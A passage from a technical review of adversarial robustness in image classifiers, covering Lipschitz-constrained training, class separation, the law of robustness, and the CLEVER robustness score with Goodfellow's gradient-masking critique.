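On MNIST, with a target of L = 0.032, the prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, where all the networks without the penalty were close to zero. This is far below the 94% at 0.3 of the best MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.194 both with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues used only one random start per attack and did not run AutoAttack. They also report that they had at first mistakenly included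 the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the networks look much more robust than they were.

They state that training does not guarantee the target L, and that the robustness they report is empirical rather than certified. At the end of training, φ exceeded the target on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. Raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced these shares to 4% and 40%, but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

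Even a network that met the target on every sampled pair could be much steeper in other directions. In d dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√d along any given direction. An MNIST image has 784 values, so a network with a slope of 0.9 in only one direction would typically have a measured slope of about 0.9/√784, or 0.032, between random neighbours. An attack that follows the gradient would move along the steep direction, where the slope is 0.9.

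## Whether a smooth classifier can also be accurate

Most of the methods described so far make a network less accurate on ordinary images. This loss may be unavoidable, or it may come from the way networks are trained. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that it comes from training, because a smooth and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. A separate theorem, the law of robustness, shows that a smooth function needs very many parameters to fit noisy data.

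### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. If two images from different classes were less than 2ε apart, perturbations of size at most ε could move both to the same point, and no classifier could give that point both labels.

They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, which they sort into nine categories.

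| Dataset | Attack size ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. For CIFAR-10, the distance of 0.212 is 54 brightness steps, while the attack can change each value by at most 8. The attacks on MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are smaller than usual, but the distances are also more than twice the usual limits of 0.3 and 4/255. CIFAR-10 is also separated in the ℓ2 norm, where Finlay and colleagues found a smallest distance of about 2.75 and the usual attack size is 0.5.

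The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of the same picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pictures that each appeared twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. With the duplicates included, the separation is zero, and no classifier can label both copies correctly, even without an attack.

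### A classifier built from distances

Let X_i be the set of all images that can belong to class i, and let dist(x, X_i) be the distance from x to the nearest of them. Yang and colleagues give each class the score

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest score. They prove that if the data are r-separated, this classifier is accurate on every image and robust to perturbations of size r.

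By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any set by at most t, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. The theorem covers only a ball of radius r around each image, but the argument holds everywhere.

An image of class y is at distance zero from X_y, so its score for that class is 0. It is at least 2r from every other class, so its other scores are at least 2, and the prediction is correct. A perturbation shorter than r raises the correct score to less than 1 and leaves the others above 1, so the prediction stays the same. (At a distance of exactly r the scores can tie.)

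With the CIFAR-10 training images as the sets X_i, r is 0.106. A perturbation of 0.031 can raise the correct class's score to at most 0.29, while the other classes' scores stay at 1.71 or more.

Leino and colleagues used a similar construction to show that a global constant can certify a finite set of images. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved that limiting the Lipschitz constant does not, in principle, reduce accuracy. For any two-class classifier whose decision regions are closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz function has the same sign as the classifier at every point. The limit restricts how steeply the function crosses the border between the classes, but the border can have any shape. The classes need a gap between them only if the classifier must also be robust within a given radius.

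### What a finite sample leaves open

Nobody has the sets X_i, which contain every possible image of a class. Replacing them with the training images turns the classifier into the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. That rule is accurate and robust on the training images, but the theorem does not cover its predictions for new ones.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with class A filling the interval from 0 to 1 and class B the interval from 2 to 3. The true gap is 1, so r is 0.5, and the theorem's classifier has its border at 1.5. If the training set contains only the input 0 from A and the input 2 from B, the nearest-neighbour rule has its border at 1. It classifies 0.95 correctly, but adding 0.06 to that input changes the answer. The gap in this sample is 2, twice the true gap. The gap in a sample is never smaller than the true gap,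 because adding inputs can never widen it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution. They argue that very close images from different classes must at least be rare, since they found none when comparing the test and training sets.

However, one of their control experiments shows that separation alone does not make a task learnable. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.125, twice the required 0.062. The distance-based classifier is therefore robust and accurate on the randomly labelled training set too, although no classifier can predict random labels for new images. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changed, at 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones.

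The choice of norm explains much of this. Two images are more than 0.062 apart in ℓ∞ if just one of their 3,072 values differs by more than that, which is true of almost any two different photographs. Separation at this scale mainly rules out near-identical images with different labels.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether standard networks can represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate, by training them on the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on those images and 99.99% under attack, so standard networks have enough capacity. Generalisation is harder. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points higher on its training images than on test images.

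Two later theorems show that even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data or require a very large network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs, for any dataset size, a family of distributions on which some classifier always has 100% robust accuracy. One coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but an attacker can flip that sign. The other coordinates are too large to flip, but how they determine the label varies across the family. With a dataset of the given size, any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely better than guessing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that for some separated data, a ReLU network must be exponentially large in the dimension even to reach high ordinary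 accuracy. They point out that this worst case does not match what people see in practice, so real images must have helpful structure beyond separation.

Reviewers of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had raised related doubts. One objected that real-world classes are not well separated, because lighting and lenses vary and objects block one another, and noted that the classifier in the proof needs all the training data at test time. The authors replied that different lighting makes the images of one class more varied but does not make a turtle look like a fish in pixel space, and that they had never intended the classifier for practical use. For classes that do overlap, they suggested removing training examples until the rest were separated, with some loss of accuracy. The reviewer raised the paper's score but wrote that the reply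 had settled only some of the concerns. The answer about lighting is fair, but separation between classes in a sample does not establish that they are separated in the distribution it came from.

### An example with an unavoidable trade-off

Yang and colleagues were partly responding to Tsipras and colleagues, who had constructed a distribution on which any classifier with high accuracy must have low robust accuracy. The first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, but is flipped with a small probability. Each of the other features is normally distributed, with a mean of η times the label.

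Suppose there are 100 of these weaker features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and η is 0.3. Their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can shift each mean from +0.3 to −0.3, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same attack cannot reverse the sign of the first feature, which has magnitude 1. But if that feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, a classifier that relies on it alone is 95% accurate.

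Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this distribution are not separated, because normal distributions extend to infinity and overlap. They add that the theorem requires perturbations of at least 2η, the full distance between the two means, while the usual attacks on images use perturbations much smaller than the distances between classes. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

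Their theorem shows that a trade-off depends on the data, but their measurements cannot establish that images are unlike this example, because a finite sample from the example would pass the same test. Among 50,000 points, half from each class, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 2 apart in ℓ∞, more than three times the attack size of 0.6. The ratio for SVHN is about the same. The points are this far apart even though the distributions overlap, because with 101 features, two points nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them.

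### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved the law of robustness in 2021. It concerns n random inputs in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1 that are partly noise. Let σ² be the average variance of the label for a given input, which is the lowest mean squared error that any predictor can achieve on new data. Suppose that a function from a class with p parameters has a training error of at most σ² − ε, so it has fitted some of the noise. As Peter (2026) states the result in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, its Lipschitz constant must then, with high probability, be at least of order

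ε·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The norm is ℓ2 throughout.

The law has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, so σ² is positive. In an r-separated distribution each image has only one possible label, so σ² is zero and the law gives no bound. It therefore does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues.
- The parameters are bounded, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.
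- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost always within a few multiples of L/√d of its mean. This is true of points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and of normally distributed inputs with a typical length of 1.

The law comes from counting functions. For a function's training error to fall below σ², its values must correlate with the noise in the labels. If the function is chosen in advance, isoperimetry limits the variation in its values to about L/√d, so the average product of variation and noise over n inputs is typically about L/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches ε is roughly exp(−ε²nd/L²), ignoring constants. A class with p bounded parameters behaves like roughly eᵖ separate functions, so one of them is likely to reach ε only if p is at least about ε²nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

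CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. For a network with 11 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, √(nd/p) is about 3.7. It falls to 1 only when the network has 153.6 million parameters, whereas a network needs only about 50,000 to fit the labels if its slope is not limited. The nearest-neighbour rule is consistent with this count, because it can fit even random labels with a large margin relative to its slope but has to store all nd numbers in the training set.

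The figure of 3.7 leaves out ε, the constants and the logarithms, so it is not a bound on any real network's Lipschitz constant. Peter gives a version with explicit constants, in which the factor in front is ε/512. Even with ε at its maximum of 1 and an isoperimetry constant of 1, the bound for this network is below 0.01. For 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the theorem also requires ε to be at least 0.69. With labels of +1 and −1, that much noise means at least 22% of the labels are wrong. These constants come from a general proof and are probably far from the best possible, but the law as proved does not explain why robust CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy.

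The dimension is also uncertain. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if images lie near a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension should replace the number of pixel values. With a dimension of 30, for example, 3.7 becomes 0.37.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation. With m hidden units, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. This matches the general formula, since such a network has about md parameters. The inputs still have to be normally distributed or spread evenly over a sphere.

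Peter replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more frequent large deviations. The original bound still holds if a measure of the class's complexity, which is larger than p, is at most 61n. For CIFAR-10 that limit is about 3 million, so the measure exceeds it for the 11-million-parameter network. The guaranteed bound for that network is smaller than the original by a factor of order √(p/n) or more, where √(p/n) is about 15.

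Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. One of their bounds doesn't depend on p and is of order ε·n^(1/d). In 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 50,000 images and would still be below 1.01 for a trillion.

Under the law, a small Lipschitz constant requires enough parameters, but having enough parameters does not guarantee a small constant. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which keep a random first layer and train only the last. These models stay sensitive to small input changes however many parameters they have. A large global constant does not prove that a network is vulnerable either, as Liang and Huang's construction showed.

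### Width and stability in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues prove a version of the law for classifiers that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier's training error is lower than the best error rate possible on new data, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), plus a term that is small in high dimensions. Such a classifier must therefore have a boundary very close to typical inputs if it has about as many parameters as training images.

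They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and between 128 and 2,048 units per layer, until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They estimated the average distance to the boundary with attacks of increasing size, and found that it grew with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were only about 50% accurate on test images, which makes them much less accurate than the classifiers that people want to make robust.

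Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that wider adversarially trained networks were less stable. They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class does not change under attack, whether or not it is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable.

The networks in the table are 34-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose parameter β weights the penalty for inconsistent predictions. A network of width 10 has ten times as many channels as the narrowest one. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs, for a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

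| β | Width | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 18 | 1 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 47.0 |
| 18 | 5 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 55.4 |
| 18 | 10 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At either value of β, stability falls as the network gets wider. At β = 6, the widest network is no more robust than the one of width 5, because its slightly higher clean accuracy does not make up for the lost stability. Researchers had often chosen β on small networks and reused it for large ones, which puts the large ones at a disadvantage. Of the values Wu and colleagues tried, the best were 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10.

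The table also supports the idea that capacity helps. The widest network at β = 18 is both more accurate and more stable than the narrowest at β = 6, so a larger network can improve on both measures if the penalty grows with it. Wu and colleagues propose a rule that adjusts the penalty automatically during training. A network of width 10 trained with this rule reached 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size.

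"Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?" attributes the loss of stability in wider networks to a larger local Lipschitz constant. It proves that near a network's random starting weights, the input gradient is at most of order the square root of the width. The paper's measurements are stronger evidence, because a growing upper bound does not prove that the gradient itself grows. The steepest gradient of the loss along ten attack steps was generally larger in wider networks throughout training.

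These findings are compatible with the law of robustness, which limits how smooth a small network can be when it fits noise but does not guarantee that training makes a large one smooth. They also do not contradict the findings of von Berg and colleagues, who trained a different kind of network and measured an average distance rather than the share of predictions that survive attacks of one size. Smoothness need not steadily increase or decrease as networks grow, since measured Lipschitz constants sometimes rise and then fall.

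### Does the law govern robust generalisation?

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, that is, whether a low loss under attack on the training data implies a low loss under attack on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for the squared loss. It defines the robust loss as the largest squared error within distance ρ of an input.

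A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lρ within that distance. If its ordinary training error is at most σ² − ε, its robust training loss is therefore at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)². Its loss on new data, with or without an attack, is at least σ². The gap between the two is then at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

For σ² = 0.25, ε = 0.09, L = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the robust training loss is at most 0.45² = 0.2025, while the robust test loss is at least 0.25. So a smooth function that has fitted noise must have a higher loss under attack on new data than on its training data.

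More and colleagues then use this gap to bound L from below. A class of functions can produce such a gap only if it is flexible enough to fit random patterns, and limiting L restricts that flexibility. For all L-Lipschitz functions, they obtain a bound of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang found without attacks. When they keep only the functions with a small robust loss on the whole distribution, the bound depends on ρ and √(r/n), where r limits the average squared robust loss. They take this as a sign that robustness changes the law among the functions that training is likely to reach.

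The dependence on ρ seems to come from the proof rather than from the functions. As n grows, the bound for the restricted class approaches (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, which is 2 in the example, because the formula for the gap gives no guarantee for steeper functions. But every function in the restricted class still fits the training data below the noise level, so the bound of order n^(1/d) also applies to these functions and eventually exceeds 2.

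The restricted bound also gives little information about images. It holds only when ε exceeds 2C·n^(−1/d), where C is an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and ε cannot exceed 1, so the bound applies only if C is below about one half. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so neither shows whether larger networks generalise better under attack. More and colleagues leave experiments, and the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use, to future work.

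## CLEVER and the estimation of slopes by sampling

Turning a margin into a certified radius requires an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and in 2018 nobody could compute a useful one for a network of ImageNet size. Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the constant from sampled gradients instead. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the certified radius. Researchers still use it in 2026, although the score can be far too high when a network is flat at the sampled points and steep elsewhere.

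### From sampled slopes to a score

Take an image x that the network assigns to class c, and a rival class j. The score depends on the lead of c over j, which is g = z_c − z_j. For ℓ2 perturbations, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R = 5 around x, and use backpropagation to find the length of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 lengths.
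3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Distributions of this family have a highest possible value, the endpoint, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide g(x) by the endpoint. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient replaces its length. The untargeted score is the lowest result from running the procedure on every rival class. Each pair of image and rival class needs 512,000 gradients. On one consumer graphics card, this takes about 24 minutes for MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, and 74 minutes for the larger Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave much the same score.

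The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a maximum is below y as

exp(−((a − y)/b)^s) for y < a,

where a is the endpoint and b and s control the width and shape. Suppose that a network has one input and its lead is g(x) = 3 − x², and that we want the score at x = 0 with R = 2. The slope at x has size 2|x|, so the slopes at random points are spread evenly between 0 and 4. The largest of ten such slopes is 3.64 on average, and the probability that it is below y is (y/4)¹⁰. For y near 4, this is close to exp(−(4 − y)/0.4), a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint 4. A good fit to many maxima therefore recovers the true constant of 4, even though no sample reaches it. The score is 3/4 = 0.75, and the lead actually falls to zero at √3, about 1.73.

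The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for one hidden layer. With enough samples, the maximum equals the highest possible value, so no such limiting distribution exists and the reverse Weibull is only an approximation. A standard test found no significant misfit for at least 93% of images on every network, but a good fit to the observed maxima is weak evidence about steep regions that no sample reached.

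Nearly all the sampled points also lie close to the surface of the ball, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is there. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball of radius 5, the chance that a random point lies within 4.9 of the centre is 0.98³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻²⁷, so all the samples are almost exactly 5 away from the image. Untargeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks needed an average distance of less than 0.3, so the procedure never samples the slopes that matter most to an attacker.

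### Scores and attacks on eleven networks

Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the distances at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. The table gives average ℓ2 values for two targets, a random wrong class and the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest probability). The MLP is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and the CNN is a convolutional network.

| Network | Random target, attack | Random target, CLEVER | Runner-up, attack | Runner-up, CLEVER |
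|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, CNN | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, distilled CNN | 2.240 | 1.340 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST, bounded-ReLU CNN | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled CNN | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded-ReLU CNN | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
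| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

A true lower bound can never exceed the distance to an adversarial example, but four of the 22 average CLEVER scores do. The two for the MLPs may be mistakes, because those networks' scores hardly change with the target while the attack distances fall sharply. The results for single ImageNet images are clearer. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target, compared with at most 4% on the other two networks. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small, but they found these errors using one attack, and a stronger one could reveal more.

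The ℓ∞ scores had the opposite fault. For Inception-v3 and a random target, the average score was 0.002, while an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method needed a distortion of 0.012. Weng and colleagues suggest that such a gap may mean a better attack exists. The score may also simply be too low, since dividing by the steepest slope assumes that the lead falls at that rate all the way to zero.

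Sampling gradients still worked much better than sampling pairs of points. A method from 1996 estimates the Lipschitz constant from the slopes between random pairs, and for the CIFAR-10 CNN it implied a safe distance of 2.497 against a random target, nearly seven times the attack distance. A line between two random points rarely runs in the steepest direction, while the gradient at a point gives the steepest slope there.

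### Two defences with higher scores

A bounded ReLU stops rising once its input passes a cap. On MNIST, using it more than doubled the average score for a random target, from 1.227 to 2.565, but the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.005 to 1.923. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign of greater resilience, which the shorter attack distance contradicts. The score probably rose because a unit beyond its cap has a slope of zero, so many sampled gradients are small even if the network is steep elsewhere. The bounded-ReLU network was also the only MNIST or CIFAR-10 network whose score depended noticeably on the number of batches.

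The other defence, defensive distillation, trains one network on the labels and a second on the first one's class probabilities. During training, both divide their logits by a temperature T, typically 100. After training, the second network runs without this division, so its logits are about 100 times larger than usual. The gradients of its loss round to zero, and many attacks fail.

Attacks had already defeated defensive distillation before CLEVER appeared. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, adapted an attack that changes a few pixels. They divided the logits by the temperature T again and changed the rule for choosing pixels, which raised the attack's success rate on MNIST from 0.45% to 96.4%. Their later attacks, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), succeeded every time. Distillation increased the average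 ℓ2 distance these attacks needed, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the temperature, which was supposed to provide the protection, had no visible effect on this distance.

Distillation raised the untargeted CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.865 on MNIST and from 0.072 to 0.130 on CIFAR-10. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the lead and its slope by 100 and leaves the score unchanged, so the enlarged logits do not explain the increase. The attack distances also rose, in agreement with the scores, but the scores were still very low. A perturbation of length 0.130, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.6 of a brightness step. A higher score than an undefended network's is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

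### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to give a vulnerable network a high score. He put a staircase function in front of it,

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255,

which rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Values in an ordinary image file are already at these levels, so h leaves them unchanged. Any adversarial image that an attacker can save as an ordinary file therefore still fools the network. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then zero, and the score takes its highest possible value, R.

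CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, which cannot have jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. In his illustration, each step is 1/255 wide and 1/255 high, and the ramp takes up one fifth of the width. The ramp therefore rises by 1/255 over a width of 1/1275, which gives it a slope of 5.

With a single input, a random point lands on a flat part with probability 4/5. Ten samples all miss the ramps about 11% of the time, but 1,024 samples practically never do. If the ramps take up a fraction r of each step, N samples all miss them with probability (1 − r)^N. With N = 512,000 and r equal to one fifty-millionth, that probability is 99%. For any fixed number of samples, the ramps can be made narrow enough that every sample misses them. Their slope is 1/r, so as they narrow, the true constant grows without limit while the estimate stays at zero.

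The ramps must be much narrower for an image, because a sample gives a zero gradient only if all its values lie on flat parts. With r = 1/5, about 614 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values lie on ramps at a typical random point. The staircase multiplies the slope by 5 for each of those values, which makes the gradient about √5 times longer. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration would therefore lower the score of an image classifier. For all 512,000 samples to miss the ramps with 99% probability, r must be about 6 × 10⁻¹², which is too small for 32-bit numbers to represent such ramps at ordinary pixel values. In practice, the danger comes from plain rounding, whose slope software computes as zero everywhere.

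Goodfellow also argued that the same failure can happen by accident. When the input to a sigmoid unit is large, its slope is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished. This problem is called gradient masking, and it also makes networks seem more robust than they are when they are tested with weak attacks.

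### The reply and what it repairs

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the evaluator should bypass the staircase when computing gradients. The technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which used it to attack defences. The image goes through the staircase as usual in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the staircase as the identity function, with slope 1, because h(x) is close to x. The sampled gradient is then the original network's gradient at the rounded image.

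They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and two transformations that block gradients. One reduces each colour value from 8 bits to 3, which makes a staircase with eight levels. The other applies JPEG compression. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores and the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed for the same images.

| Target | No transformation | Reduced bit depth | JPEG | Attack distance |
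|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations now lower the score by 19% to 28% instead of inflating it. The reply therefore removes the false impression of robustness that Goodfellow described when the transformation is known and changes the image only slightly.

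However, using BPDA for a score is riskier than using it for an attack. An attacker needs only a helpful direction and can run the real network to check whether the perturbation worked. CLEVER uses the length of the gradient, without checking whether it is right for the network with its transformation. Reducing the bit depth rounds a colour value of 63 down to 32 but leaves 64 unchanged, so a single brightness step can change what the network receives by 32 steps. There are seven such jumps between the eight levels, so 14 of the 256 colour values are next to a jump. The identity function has no jumps, so the score of 0.102 describes the network behind the transformation, and the two together may be easier to attack.

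Weng and colleagues also answered the points about numerical precision. Goodfellow had argued that no function on a digital computer is truly Lipschitz unless it is constant, because rounded outputs change in jumps. They replied that backpropagation applies the rules of calculus to each operation and does not compare rounded outputs, which is a good answer. They added that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final layer by using logits, but this doesn't help with sigmoid units inside the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any input above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and backpropagation then gives a slope of zero.

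CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input, but a designer may not know that training has saturated some of the hidden units. If every gradient were zero, CLEVER would return its maximum possible score, R, which would look suspicious. Partial masking could produce a believable score. Using BPDA does not turn the estimate into a bound either. CLEVER scores for Inception-v3 were too high for at least 15% of images, even though the network had no defence that hid its gradients.

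Gradient masking inflates the CLEVER score when it makes gradients short, but not all masking does this. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) examined a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks of size 16/255. At 8/255, the network had 77% accuracy under a one-step attack and zero under AutoAttack. Its loss gradients had an average length of 0.74, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network of the same design, but they pointed in directions that soon stopped being useful. A score that divides by gradient length would probably be low for such a network, as it should be.

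### The second-order score

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduced a version that uses curvature. Let γ be the lead at the image, b the length of its gradient there, and a the largest spectral norm of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) within the ball. Taylor's theorem then gives

g(x + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

The right-hand side reaches zero at

‖δ‖ = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a,

and the score is this distance or R, whichever is smaller. For the earlier example, g(x) = 3 − x² at x = 0, we have γ = 3, b = 0 and a = 2. The formula gives √12/2 = √3, which is exactly the distance at which the lead falls to zero, whereas the first-order score was 0.75.

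In a real network, *a* has to be estimated by sampling and fitting an endpoint, as the slope is in the original score. Weng and colleagues tested a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations. For the runner-up class, the second-order score was higher than the first-order score on 82% of images. For a random class, it was higher on only 24% and averaged 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the first-order score. Both averages were far below the attack's average distance of 0.264.

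The new formula requires a network with second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so sampling would give a = 0, and the score would be calculated as if the slope at the image continued unchanged in every direction. Sampling fails in a similar way on the staircase.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

CLEVER still has a good reputation. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which studies attacks that hide people from an object detector, calls it "a reliable and well-established measure of local adversarial robustness". The paper borrows the idea of using a network's local geometry to predict how hard an attack will be, but does not compute the CLEVER score. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists CLEVER among its robustness metrics and correctly describes it as an estimate of a lower bound.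 Han and Kim mention it among efforts to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, although a sampled estimate is not an upper bound.

Some recent papers use the name CLEVER for a different quantity. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient norm itself, rather than the lead divided by that norm, so a lower value is supposed to mean a more robust network. On CIFAR-10 it reports 1.35 for a vision transformer and 1.99 for ResNet-18. Yet the transformer was easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on 39% of the transformer's images and 23% of ResNet-18's, and PGD succeeded on 97% and 89%. Another comparison in the paper lists a change from 0.02 to 2.02 as a 42.61% reduction, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

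Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, depart further from the original. They take 100 test samples of one class of network traffic, average the distances between all pairs, and call the result a CLEVER score. The formula doesn't involve the classifier, so it gives the same value for every model, including their random forest, which lost 73 percentage points of accuracy under the smallest attack, and one of their neural networks, which kept 95.5% accuracy.

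*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) replaces uniform sampling with a method that draws more points from the more promising parts of the region. This helps most when gradients vanish in some places and vary widely in others, which the paper describes as common in deep and wide networks. The method must still find a non-zero gradient before it can concentrate its samples nearby, so it would also miss sufficiently narrow ramps. It is also far from practical for the largest current models.

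## Estimates checked against exact values and bounds

For a small network, a solver can compute the local Lipschitz constant exactly, so we can measure the errors of CLEVER and other estimates. For larger networks, proved upper bounds can provide a partial check on these estimates. For an ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50, the only upper bound in use is the product of the layers' norms, which exceeds the steepest slope found at the training images by about 40 orders of magnitude.

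### The exact constant as an optimisation problem

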